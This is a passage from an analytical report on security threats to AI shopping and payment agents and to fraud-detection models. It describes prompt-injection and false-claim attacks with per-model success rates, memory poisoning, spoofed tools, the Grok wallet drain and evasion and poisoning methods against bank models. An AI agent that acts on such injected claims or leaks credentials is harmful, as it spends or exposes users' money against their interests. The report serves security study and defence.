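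The harm also differs. The credential attack exposes a label such as the card brand and last four digits, which breaches privacy but isn't enough to spend the money. Google accepted it as a bug of moderate severity, and it still worked when Louck and colleagues wrote their paper. The cart attack puts wrong data into a signed document, which a comparison with the original listing can reveal. That comparison can't reveal the false claim, because the cart contains a real product at its advertised price. The price, payee and total checks in A-VIP, the defence that Louck and colleagues propose, accepted all 68 carts from successful attacks of this kind.

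A user who is present can still reject the more expensive product. However, the confirmation screen would be accurate but would not show the cheaper pair that the agent had ruled out.

### How widely the false claim works

The false claim worked on all seventeen Google models that Louck and colleagues tried, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. More capable models were no safer. The claim worked 61.9% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 67.1% on a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 33.3% on the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, one of the smallest models. Gemini 2.5 Pro at first appeared to resist every time because a length limit cut off its replies before they named a product, and the scoring counted each one as a refusal.

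Two models from other companies served as comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted the claim 41.1% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 only 1.2%.

The software around the model made little difference. Besides AP2, the researchers tested uAgents, a system in which agents exchange messages, and CoralOS, in which a coordinator picks among agents in a marketplace. A false claim moved the choice to the more expensive product in 30 of 30 trials on uAgents and 29 of 30 on CoralOS. Without the claim, neither system chose the more expensive product in any of 30 trials. In all three systems, an agent reads a seller's text and then chooses for the buyer.

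Whether a false claim manipulates an assistant can depend on how the text reaches it. Louck and colleagues pasted their strongest false claim into a chat with Google's consumer assistant, which rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched the same claim from an ordinary web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. Three other wordings succeeded in 7, 11 and 12 of 12 trials, and a page without any false claim never changed the recommendation. The researchers infer that the assistant filters what users type more strictly than what it retrieves. If so, the stricter filter does little to protect shoppers, because assistants nearly always get merchants' text by retrieving it.

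The assistant's premium model did no better, following the strongest claim in 11 of 13 trials. In one of its two refusals, it correctly identified the page as a test of prompt injection. These figures are rough because each condition had only 8 to 13 trials, but the difference from the clean page is hard to explain by chance.

### Whether resistance can be trained

Louck and colleagues conclude from Claude Opus 5's result that resistance appears to be trainable. Their other measurements show that this resistance would be a separate skill from refusing commands. Google's Gemma 4 31B followed the instruction to look up another customer in 5% of 20 trials but accepted the false stock claim 67% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed an instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios but acted on an equivalent factual claim in 9 of 32. The scenarios were not matched, so the size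 of that difference is uncertain.

In that second set of factual claims, 27 models from six organisations gave in 71.8% of the time overall. Claude Opus 5 never did, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did so in 3.1% of scenarios. So at least two companies have produced models that usually resist.

The spread in results shows that a commercial model can resist manipulation and that general capability is not enough to make it do so. It does not show which training produces resistance, because the researchers compared finished models, which differ in size, training data and much else, and did not train any themselves.

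It is also unclear from the resistant model's replies what it had learned. Claude Opus 5 declined to recommend an unfamiliar premium brand, proposed a third product, or checked availability with the merchant. Caution about unfamiliar brands would also count against an honest new seller, and checking with the merchant helps only if the merchant corrects its false claim. A better test would mix true and false stock claims, because a model that rejected every stock claim would score perfectly on the false ones but be of little use for shopping.

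Buyers have little to help them choose a model. In tests of the credential attack on eight models from seven organisations, with 20 trials per model, leak rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Two models at the same price leaked in 95% and 85% of trials, while one Google model leaked in 5% and another in 95%.

### Corrupted tools, memories and messages

An agent can also get false information from its own memory. *AI Agents in Cryptoland* (2025) examined ElizaOS, a platform for building agents that can hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Agents on the platform may share a memory, and an attacker who plants a false entry in it can affect what another agent does later, including where it sends funds.

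Even the strongest models followed false memories more than half the time, according to Princeton University's account of the research. Putting special tags around untrusted input worked well against injected instructions but did nothing against corrupted memories, probably because an agent normally treats its memory as its own record. Further training aimed at security cut the attack's success rate to about 2% on simpler tasks. This is more direct evidence that training can help than a comparison of finished models, but it concerns memories rather than merchants' claims, and the researchers were unsure the result would hold in more complex settings.

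Aviv and colleagues show how a tool can corrupt the limits in a mandate before the user approves them. In their example, a user wants a camera for no more than $50 and will be away when the agent buys it. The shopping side uses several agents, one of which compares the draft mandate with the user's request and warns of any difference. The attack then needs three things to go wrong in turn:

1. A software update has loosened the checking agent's instructions, so it now accepts a difference that the context seems to justify.
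2. The merchant's terms state that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80.
3. The merchant's price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee. The shopping agent copies $80 into the mandate as the maximum and leaves out the list of allowed payees.

The checking agent raises no warning. The trusted surface shows the higher limit as headroom for the checkout, and the user approves it. The merchant later charges $80 for the same camera, within the signed limit.

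The attack fails if any one of the three steps is missing or if the user questions the $80. The example mainly shows that a spending limit is only as reliable as the information used to set it, which here came from the merchant.

In another demonstration, all the companies on a payment platform share a tool server. A competitor of the camera shop adds a tool with nearly the same name as the official price-quote tool. The shopping agent sends some requests to it by mistake, revealing details of live transactions. The competitor returns correct prices, so nobody notices. It then uses those details to call functions reserved for the credential provider, which responds because the call arrives over a trusted connection. AP2 signs mandates and receipts but not tool calls, so the signed records do not show which server answered a request or which company made it.

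### Scoring 48 threats

Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats, including the ones in these demonstrations, and group them by what the attacker corrupts. Ten concern the information an agent works from, nine the authority to sign, thirteen the software and directories that AP2 relies on, nine the state of a transaction, and seven the records needed to settle a dispute.

Which threats apply depends on how a company builds its system. The catalogue covers five arrangements:

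- one shopping agent dealing with one merchant agent
- the same pair, each with its own tool server
- several specialised agents on each side
- a marketplace that stands in front of many sellers
- a shopping agent and a merchant agent that share a tool server

Eight threats rate as High in at least one arrangement. They include poisoning the information behind a mandate, manipulating a tool's output, and the two attacks described earlier, which exploit a lookalike version address and unsigned risk signals. Another arises when a credential provider serves many merchants but doesn't record which merchant each payment token belongs to, so one merchant could collect a token meant for a rival's customer.

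The researchers rate severity with the Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which averages two scores out of ten. The first comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry uses for ordinary software flaws. The second is the sum of ten factors that may make an attack on an AI agent worse, such as the agent's autonomy, memory and use of tools, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. AIVSS then multiplies the average by one number for how mature the threat is and another for any protections in place.

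Poisoning the information behind a mandate has a CVSS score of 8.3 and an agent score of 6.5. The maturity factor is 0.97, because the attack has worked in a demonstration but has not appeared in a real deployment. The protection factor is 1, meaning that no protections are assumed. The result is:

(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2

Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, so this one only just qualifies.

Aviv and colleagues justify the simple average on the grounds that both scores run from 0 to 10, so the result stays in that range and the two count equally. But any weights that add up to one would keep the result in range, and that argument doesn't show why the two should count equally. The weights matter for threats near the boundary between Medium and High. If the agent score carried two-thirds of the weight, the poisoning threat would fall to 6.9, which is Medium. If CVSS carried two-thirds, mandate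 replay by a single agent would rise from 6.3 to 7.0, which is High.

Averaging also means that a low agent score lowers a conventional attack's rating, even though the agent factors are meant to represent amplification. Replay's CVSS score of 8.9 is higher than poisoning's, but its final rating is lower. An attack with the maximum CVSS score of 10 and no agent factors could be rated no higher than 4.9, or Medium. The ratings are therefore a reasonable guide to where AI adds risk to AP2, but a poor one to which attack would cost a company most.

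One person assigned the original ratings. To test them, the researchers asked eight people from universities and industry to rate a sample of 25 threats with the same rubric. Each person rated 15, and 111 of the resulting 120 ratings (92.5%) fell in the same severity band as the original. This is good evidence that other people can apply the rubric consistently, but it doesn't test the formula, because the researchers used the same one to score everyone's answers. The bands are also wide (medium runs from 4.0 to 6.9), so two people can disagree considerably about a threat and still place it in the same band. Krippendorff's alpha, one of the study's measures of agreement, was 0.80, but its confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98.

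The researchers checked the catalogue's coverage with STRIDE-GPT, an automated tool for listing security threats. The tool fully or partly identified 32 of the catalogue's 48 threats and found no new ones. This is mildly reassuring about the catalogue's completeness, though the tool worked from the researchers' own description of AP2 and would probably miss anything that description overlooks.

### Attempts to make agents pay

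Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence consists of web pages built to attack agents. Finding such a page proves that someone attempted an attack, but proving a loss also requires finding an agent that read the page and paid.

*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes pages with hidden instructions that the team found while monitoring the web. The attackers' aims included making unauthorised transactions, leaking sensitive information and promoting phishing sites. Unit 42 rates attempted unauthorised transactions as high severity, but it bases its ratings on the attacker's intent because it has little information about which attacks succeed. Its best-known example is a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to get it past an AI reviewer. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling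 a deployed ad-checking system.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two attack campaigns. In the first, fraudsters built a site that resembled the documentation for a piece of programming software and pushed it up the search rankings. An agent looking for help with a coding error would find text, hidden from human visitors, that presented a $3 licence as the solution. The site accepted card payments through Stripe or a small sum in the cryptocurrency ether. Zscaler linked the site to ten code repositories that led to similar sites.

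Zscaler, which like Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, then tested the site on its own agent in a sandbox, with a payment tool but no real money. Of the 26 language models tested, four made the payment: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler removed spending limits to measure the greatest possible exposure, but an ordinary limit, such as $50 for software, would hardly have mattered for a $3 payment.

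The second campaign used a fake site for DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to convince agents that it was the official one. When Zscaler also gave the models the real site for reference, none accepted the fake. Without that reference, one model accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and a different model accepted it when it appeared alone.

Zscaler did not confirm that any real agent had paid. The fraudsters' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site asked for, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier scams. The wallet's history does not show whether anyone paid by card, because card payments do not appear on a blockchain.

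Later accounts of the same research were less careful. The headline of SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments* reads as if agents had made real payments. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, goes further and reports financial losses. Both rely on Zscaler's research, which documented payments by agents only in its own sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* kept closer to the evidence, reporting that attackers had begun to plant instructions for agents to find. Anyone counting incidents from press coverage could mistake this one set of attempts for three cases of fraud.

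### Copycat shops in a chatbot's answers

The copycat Russell & Bromley shops involve a simpler false claim, about who runs a website. RUSI's account of the case comes from Ask Silver by way of a report in the *Guardian*. According to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results*, the service asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley bags and received products, prices and source links, some of which led to fraudulent shops. Ask Silver found imitations of the homeware chain Dunelm in the same way.

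National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, a statement issued with Ask Silver, adds that the sites took payment for goods that never arrived and received hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations. It does not give the number of buyers or the amount they lost. The customers made the payments themselves, so the case is not a recorded loss by a payment agent.

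The word "poisoned" in the statement's title is also doubtful. National Trading Standards cites laboratory research showing that a small number of malicious documents in a model's training data can change its behaviour, but that research did not examine these shops. ARY News' *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* reports that OpenAI responded by removing the sites from ChatGPT's search index. This suggests that ChatGPT found them through a live web search rather than through poisoned training data. The difference affects the remedy, because a company can quickly delete a page from an index but cannot easily remove its influence from a trained model.

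### A confirmed loss from a crypto wallet

The clearest recorded loss happened on 4 May 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database. It involved Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, and Bankr, a crypto service with its own agent. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for any X account that interacts with it, and had created one for Grok that nobody at xAI administered. Bankr's founder explained in CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet.

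An attacker used a membership token in a Grok-linked crypto wallet, apparently widening what the wallet could transfer. The attacker then posted a message on X containing Morse code. Bankr's agent took Grok's public reply as a payment instruction and sent the money. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the transfer at 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB, worth between $150,000 and $200,000.

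The attacker used an injected instruction to make a chatbot post a message to Bankr's agent, without stealing a private key. Bankr's agent acted on the message, which came from the account that controlled the wallet, and had no way to tell that a stranger had prompted it. The attack worked because the agent treated anything the chatbot posted in public as its owner's consent to a payment, even though the chatbot's purpose is to reply to strangers.

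About 80% of the money was later returned and the rest is in dispute, according to Bankr's statements in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. At the lower valuation, the disputed amount is roughly $30,000.

This case shows little about how often ordinary payment agents lose money, because it was unusual for a public chatbot to control a wallet that the chatbot's maker did not manage. It may also be easier to document than most, since both the blockchain transfer and the messages that triggered it were public. A business whose agent paid a false invoice would have a private bank record and little reason to publicise the payment. RUSI's invoice case remains hypothetical, but the lack of a documented example is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

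## Evading and poisoning fraud-detection models

A fraudster can choose a payment's amount and timing to influence a fraud-detection model's score. Prompt injection does not work on such a model because it takes no text as input.

An evasion attack shapes a fraudulent transaction so that a trained model scores it as legitimate, without changing the model. A poisoning attack makes the model worse by corrupting the data the bank uses to train or retrain it. One payment can do both, because a fraud that evades the model today may enter next month's training data labeled as legitimate.

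Models also lose accuracy when nobody is attacking them, because customers' habits change. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini et al., 2020) gives the example of a customer whose spending jumps because they are buying a car. Researchers call such changes concept drift, and some use the same term for fraudsters' new methods. But ordinary customers, unlike fraudsters, don't change their habits in response to the model. If a bank becomes stricter about transfers at night, customers who have started paying bills at night will carry on, while a fraudster will switch to the afternoon.

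### The attacker's problem

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, divide the features of a card transaction into three groups. The attacker controls some (*c*), such as the amount. The attacker knows others but cannot change them (*k*), such as the type of card. The rest are unknown to the attacker (*u*), such as the cardholder's past purchases. If *s* is the model's score and *τ* is the bank's threshold, the attacker is looking for new values *c′* such that

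s(c′, k, u) < τ and V(c′) ≥ v

where *V* is what the payment is worth to the attacker and *v* is the least they will accept.

Suppose a £900 transfer to a new payee at 3 a.m. scores 0.7, and the threshold is 0.5. The same transfer at noon might score 0.55, and a £600 transfer at noon might score 0.4. The attacker can get £600 but has to give up £300. If the attacker didn't need to preserve the transfer's value, evasion would be trivial, since a £1 transfer evades almost any model. Because value matters, a model can reduce losses even when fraudsters evade it, by forcing them to take less.

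### What evasion does to a bank's alerts

Suppose the invented bank from earlier handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its model catches 800 of those. The table shows what happens if evasion halves the share of frauds caught. The last column assumes that the bank then lowers its threshold until it catches 80% again, and that this doubles the false-alarm rate to 1%.

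| | Ordinary day | Evasion halves the catch | Bank lowers its threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 800 | 400 | 800 |
| Frauds missed | 200 | 600 | 200 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 4,995 | 9,990 |
| Total alerts | 5,795 | 5,395 | 10,790 |
| Share of alerts that are fraud | 13.8% | 7.4% | 7.4% |

Missed frauds triple, but the number of alerts falls by only 7%. The share of alerts that are fraud drops more sharply, but it would drop just as much on a day with fewer fraud attempts. If fraudsters had attempted only 500 payments and the model had caught 80% of them, the bank would also have seen 400 real frauds among roughly 5,400 alerts. The bank can't tell a successful attack from a drop in fraud attempts until customers report the frauds the model missed, which may take weeks.

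### Why attacks on image classifiers carry over badly

Most research on evasion concerns images. An attacker changes many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that recognised a panda now labels it a gibbon. These methods work badly against payment models.

An attacker can set few of a payment's features directly, and many of the features the model uses are aggregates that the bank computes from the account's history. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) discusses one such aggregate, the number of transactions on a card in the past 24 hours. An attack method designed for images might recommend raising that count from 5 to 12. The fraudster can't edit the count and would have to move several other transactions into the same 24 hours, which would change other aggregates too. Sometimes no set of real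 payments would produce the recommended values.

In an appendix, Carminati and colleagues tested three attack methods designed for images on bank data. They assumed an insider who could put aggregate features directly into the bank's system. Two of the methods succeeded 98% and 99% of the time, but only 16% of their results also worked on another model. The third succeeded 12% of the time, and 9% of its results worked on another model.

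Attackers also can't make unlimited queries. Some attacks on image classifiers send a long series of slightly different inputs to find where the classifier's decision changes. With a payment system, every query is an attempted fraud, and the attacker may lose the use of the card after a refusal. Even an accepted payment is an unreliable signal, because the bank may discover the fraud later and close the account.

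Payments are easier to attack than images in one respect. An altered image has to look normal to a person, but hardly anyone looks at a payment the model has passed. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that imperceptibility should not be part of a card fraudster's goal.

### Early experiments with surrogate models

An attacker who can't query the bank's model freely can train a substitute, called a surrogate, on similar data and test payments on it first. This works to the extent that attacks transfer, meaning that transactions that evade the surrogate also evade the bank's model. Many attacks do transfer, because models trained on similar data often separate fraud from legitimate payments in similar ways.

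Carminati and colleagues, at the Politecnico di Milano, tested evasion of fraud-detection models in 2020 on about a million real transfers from an Italian banking group. The data contained no known fraud, so they added synthetic frauds designed with bank experts. Their least-informed attacker knew nothing about the bank's model but had an older set of bank transactions for training a surrogate, plus a month of each victim's transfers. The attacker could choose only the amount and timing of each payment, and submitted only those that the surrogate did not flag.

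They reported evasion rates of roughly 60% to 100%. These rates are easier to interpret alongside the share of ordinary synthetic frauds that each detector missed.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Frauds missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 4% | 60–63% |
| XGBoost (trees that correct earlier trees' errors) | 6% | 80–87% |
| Active learning (a hybrid trained on analysts' feedback) | 10% | 54–84% |
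| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of features) | 54% | 98–100% |
| Banksealer (the bank's own system) | 89% | 75–95% |

The two columns use different mixes of fraud, so the comparison is rough, but it still changes how to interpret the results. Banksealer was already missing most fraud, which the researchers attributed to keeping the settings chosen by the bank's analysts, so its high evasion rate is weak evidence of the attack's effectiveness. The effect on the random forest is much clearer, because the share of fraud it missed rose from 4% to about 60%.

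The random forest also limited losses. In one scenario, the attacker tried to take €4 million from 80 customers in transfers of €2,500. About €650,000 got past the random forest, compared with €2.3 million past logistic regression. The random forest detected the attacker at least once for 93% of victims, but for 68% in a scenario with fewer and larger transfers.

Knowing more about the bank's system helped attackers surprisingly little. Evasion rates against the neural network were 85–89% for an attacker who knew nothing about it and 85–93% for one who knew how the bank computed its features. An attacker with a perfect copy of the model evaded it every time, but that follows from the design, since the attacker can discard every payment the copy would catch.

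The hard part of this attack is getting the data. Carminati and colleagues say that banks guard their transaction records closely, and that an attacker would need malware or phishing to obtain each victim's history. Both their datasets came from the same bank, so the experiment can't show how well a surrogate built on one bank's customers works against another bank.

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony attacked fraud checks on transactions in general. They assumed that the attacker had the training data but did not know what kind of model the target was. Existing attack software gave poor results at first because it stopped once the fraud score fell below 0.5. Fraud is so rare that real thresholds are often far lower. With a threshold of 0.05, for example, a payment scoring 0.3 would still raise an alert. They then gave the software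 the true threshold and stopped it from altering fields that a customer can't edit.

After these changes, the attack succeeded for every fraudulent transaction in the test. Against a production system, the success rate was 13.6%. That is still serious if a fraudster has many stolen cards, but the gap is a reason not to treat laboratory results as forecasts.

Cartella and colleagues also tried to avoid changing the fields that human investigators check most often, which seems to conflict with Lunghi and colleagues' view that fraudsters needn't worry about human review. Whether human review matters depends on the payment. A retailer may have someone check a risky order before shipping it, whereas an instant transfer goes through within seconds.

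### Learning from accepted and refused payments

In February 2025, Lunghi and colleagues published their own attack, which needs neither a stolen dataset nor malware on the victim's device. It uses reinforcement learning. A program proposes values for the features it controls, receives a reward if the detector accepts the transaction, and gradually favours values that have worked. It has no access to the detector's score, only to whether the payment went through.

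The researchers tested the attack on synthetic card transactions and on a widely used public dataset of European card payments from September 2013. The table shows results for cases where the attacker controlled only some of the features. Each success rate is an average over all attempts so far. "Mimicry" is the best result from a simpler attack that copies the statistics of genuine payments.

| Data and detector | Ordinary frauds missed | First 300 attempts | First 4,000 attempts | Mimicry |
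|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random forest | 18% | 24% | 28% | 26% |
| Synthetic, neural network | 19% | 80% | 97% | 33% |
| European cards, random forest | 9% | 46% | 64% | 34% |
| European cards, neural network | 10% | 88% | 96% | 26% |

In the synthetic rows, the attacker did not know any of the features computed from the customer's or the shop terminal's history. The attack hardly affected the random forest, which missed 18% of frauds even without it, but the neural network failed almost completely. The two detectors caught ordinary fraud about equally well, so a bank that compared them only on past fraud would not have noticed this difference. Carminati and colleagues had also found random forests harder to evade than neural networks, using quite different data and a different attack.

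The number of attempts is the main obstacle for a real fraudster. At a 24% success rate, 300 attempts would result in 228 refusals, and each could lose the fraudster a stolen card. Against the neural network, there would be about 60 refusals. For the attack to work, the bank would also have to leave its model unchanged and fail to notice a run of refused payments.

The data raise further doubts because the researchers balanced their datasets, making fraud far more common than in real payments. The publishers of the European card data also anonymised it by combining the original features into 28 abstract numbers, so outsiders can't tell which of these numbers a fraudster could influence. Lunghi and colleagues assigned control at random, which shows how well the attack works with different amounts of control but not how much control a real fraudster has.

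### Which features a fraudster can actually change

The same anonymised data caused a bigger problem for *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, August 2025). The study gave an attacker full access to a logistic regression model and used a standard method for attacking image models, which moves every feature a fixed distance in whichever direction raises the model's error. The share of frauds caught fell from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 altered frauds then tried on a random forest, 34 also evaded it.

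In the study's one complete example, the attack changed each of the 28 abstract features by 2.2, the recorded time by 2.2 seconds and the amount from 19.73 to 17.53. A fraudster could pay slightly less or wait two seconds, but there is no known way to make a payment that shifts those 28 features by exactly the required amounts, and such a payment may not exist. The study shows that the two models share weaknesses, but not that a fraudster could exploit them. It is also weak evidence against the finding that random forests resist evasion better, because the attack could change every feature.

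In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked the same neural network under different rules to measure how much the rules matter. Under the loosest rules, the attack could change any feature by a small amount, even if this produced nonsense, such as a card that was partly Visa and partly Mastercard. Under the strictest, every record had to remain valid, and the attack could change only features that a real attacker might influence.

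Their main measure, PR-AUC, runs from 0 to 1 and summarises the share of frauds a model catches and the share of its alerts that are correct, over all thresholds. A model that ranked payments at random would have a PR-AUC of about the share of payments in the data that are fraudulent.

| Data | No attack | Any feature may change | Valid records and realistic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online card payments | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.412 |
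| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.501 |
| Loan defaults | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

On the online card payment data, one attack seemed highly effective until the attacker had to obey realistic limits. It then produced, on average, only 4.3 valid records that changed the model's decision, out of a test set of roughly 12,000.

The limits gave no protection on the loan data. About a fifth of the loans defaulted, so a score of 0.105 is worse than random ranking. The model relied on the kind of details that applicants supply themselves, such as their income and the loan's purpose. In the card data, most of the useful information was in features that the researchers judged an outsider could not change. Banks can therefore reduce their exposure by relying more on features that fraudsters can't set.

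The loan data also shows how a careless test can make a model look safe. Running the unrestricted attack and then discarding invalid records left only 3.7 successful attacks on average, compared with 2,832 when the attack kept each record valid throughout.

These results may understate some risks. The attack could make only small changes, a limit taken from image research, where the altered picture has to look like the original. A fraudster has no reason to stay close to an original payment and can halve the amount or use a different card. The researchers acknowledge that future tests should measure changes by what they cost the attacker.

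### Training a model on attacks

The most effective defence in these experiments is adversarial training. The bank attacks its own model, adds the altered frauds to the training data, labelled as fraud, trains the model further and repeats the process. With card payments, the altered frauds also need correct aggregates, or the model learns to recognise transactions that could never occur.

Melo and colleagues, mostly at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, developed a program that does this. It changes only what a fraudster could change, such as the amount, time, location or card, and then works out how the aggregates would change. Some updates are exact. If $1,200 has been charged to a card in the past hour, including a $100 purchase, reducing that purchase to $50 makes the total $1,150. Moving a payment to another time is harder because different transactions then fall within the hour,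 so separate models estimate the new values.

They also worked with fraud experts to give each change a cost score out of 100. Hiding one's network address scores 3, while switching to a completely different card scores 49. These scores are illustrative, but they reflect a fraudster's real choices more closely than a limit on how much each feature may change.

The method was tested on about 34 million online card payments from a payment network, 1.2% of them fraudulent. Moderate attacks reduced the original model's performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones left it no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage but made the model perform 4% to 7% worse on ordinary payments.

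If that loss applied directly to the frauds the hypothetical bank catches, the bank would miss another 32 to 56 frauds a day, whether or not anyone was attacking. Evasion that halved the number caught would make it miss another 400 a day. The defence is worth having if the bank expects serious evasion even a few days a month, but is hard to justify if such evasion never happens. There are no published figures on how often serious evasion happens.

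Zeng and colleagues also found that adversarial training was the best defence for their neural network when the attacker faced realistic limits. It raised PR-AUC under attack from 0.412 to 0.453 on the online card payments and from 0.105 to 0.316 on the loans. Clipping unusually high or low values, a much simpler defence, made no difference on the loans and worsened results on both sets of card payments.

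### Attackers who control both ends of a payment

Some models examine the network of payments between accounts rather than single transactions. Money launderers may control the accounts on both sides of a payment, which could let them manipulate this network too.

Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) tested evasion on simulated bank data in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*. Their attacker could redirect illicit transfers to other criminal accounts but could not change the sender, the amount or anyone else's payments. The most effective redirections reduced the model's PR-AUC by up to a fifth, but by under 5% when the attacker redirected 5% or less of the illicit transfers. Random redirections had much less effect.

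This attacker knew everything about the model and could see the whole payment network. No criminal is likely to have that much information, so the result is closer to a worst case than a prediction. Adversarial training reduced the damage to about what random redirection caused, even when the attacker redirected half of the illicit transfers. It changed performance on unaltered data by no more than 1.3 percentage points, so the defence does not always hurt performance as much as it did on Feedzai's card payments.

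### Poisoning through missed fraud

An outsider normally can't edit a bank's training data but can still influence it, because banks retrain their models on recent payments and an unreported fraud looks like a legitimate payment. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when an attacker exploits this.

The attacker begins with small transfers that resemble the victim's usual payments. If the model misses them, the bank labels them legitimate and includes them in the next training round. The model learns that such payments are normal for this customer, and the attacker gradually takes larger amounts.

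Paladini and colleagues, from the same university as Carminati and colleagues, tested this on real Italian bank transfers with added synthetic fraud. An attacker who knew everything about the model stole up to €1 million from 30 victims undetected. When the attacker had partial or no knowledge of the model, the bank detected 55% to 91% of attacks, but often too late. The attacks could last up to two months, and the average amount stolen ranged from about €42,000 to €388,000 depending on the set-up.

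These amounts include what the attacker could have stolen by evasion without poisoning, so they do not measure the effect of poisoning alone. The experiment also assumes that the bank protects a victim only when its model detects a fraud, but many customers would notice repeated transfers to strangers and call the bank. The attack seems most plausible against accounts that people rarely check, or businesses with so many payments that a few more would not stand out.

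Poisoning is much easier for someone who can change labels. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the labels reduced the share of frauds caught from 88% to 47%. That result does not apply directly to payments. At the invented bank, flipping 5% of a day's labels at random would mark about 50,000 legitimate payments as fraud, or more than 50 for every real fraud still correctly labelled. An insider or someone who had broken into the bank's systems might do that, but a fraudster sending payments could not.

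### Guarding the retraining

Filters that remove unusual training examples do not help much against the Milan attack, because the attacker's payments are designed to look normal. Paladini and colleagues tried a different defence, similar to adversarial training, in which the bank alters randomly chosen legitimate payments in ways a fraudster might. It then checks which altered payments its model would miss, labels them as fraud, and trains the model on them.

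Against attackers with limited knowledge, the defence usually reduced the amount stolen by between 32% and 96%, and sometimes stopped the attack completely. Against attackers who knew the whole system, including the defence, the reduction was between 18% and 84%. The exception was the active-learning detector, which improved less and in some cases did worse.

False alarms rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. For the invented bank, that would mean about 5,700 to 9,100 false alarms a day instead of 4,995. At the upper end, the defence would take much of the analysts' time and inconvenience thousands more customers every day.

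A bank could also train on confirmed frauds immediately but wait two months before labelling other payments legitimate, which gives customers time to report a problem. However, the model would then learn about changes in customers' habits two months late and raise more false alarms in the meantime. *FraudFox* (2026) describes a less drastic approach for online orders, which varies how much each newly labelled order counts when the system updates itself. It treats the risk of fraudsters gaming those updates as a separate problem.

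Testing a retrained model on a fixed set of past frauds before deploying it would catch a sudden loss of accuracy. The test could still miss a slow, targeted attack, because such an attack mainly weakens the model for the victims' accounts and barely affects its overall results.

Random checks on payments the model has passed are not much better. On an ordinary day, the invented bank misses 200 frauds among roughly 994,000 payments that raise no alert. If analysts checked 5,000 of those at random, they would expect to find one fraud, or three during an attack that halved the number of frauds the model caught.

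## Fraud screening by language-model agents, and of payments made by agents

When a payment triggers an alert, an analyst reads the bank's records on the customer and the payee and decides whether to release the money. Banks have begun to give parts of this work to language-model agents. Unlike fraud-detection models, these agents read text, so a fraudster can try to influence them through what they read. Software also now makes some of the payments that banks screen, although many of the signs of fraud banks look for are in how people behave.

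### What screening agents read

Language models can use information that conventional fraud models, which work on tables of numbers and categories, mostly ignore. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026) lists this information: customer names, email and shipping addresses, product descriptions and merchant details. For example, an analyst might notice at once that an email address doesn't fit the customer's name, but a numerical model can't use that mismatch.

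Some systems handle whole investigations. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that drafts suspicious activity reports, which banks file with the authorities when they suspect money laundering. Separate agents plan the work, identify the type of crime, gather outside intelligence and check that the draft complies with the rules.

Outsiders can write much of what such an agent reads:

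- **Payment references.** The sender of a bank transfer chooses the message that goes with it. Abusers in Australia have used one-cent payments to send threats to their victims, and CommBank's *AI war against 'one cent' family violence perpetrators* (2026) says the bank has stopped more than a million abusive messages since 2020. A fraudster could use the same field to write to a screening agent.
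- **Customer documents.** A customer who has to explain a payment may upload an invoice or a contract, and a fraudster can forge either.
- **Web pages.** An agent that looks up an unfamiliar payee may read a website that the payee wrote.
- **Earlier case notes.** An agent may copy an attacker's text into its summary of one case, and another agent may later read that summary as the bank's own record.

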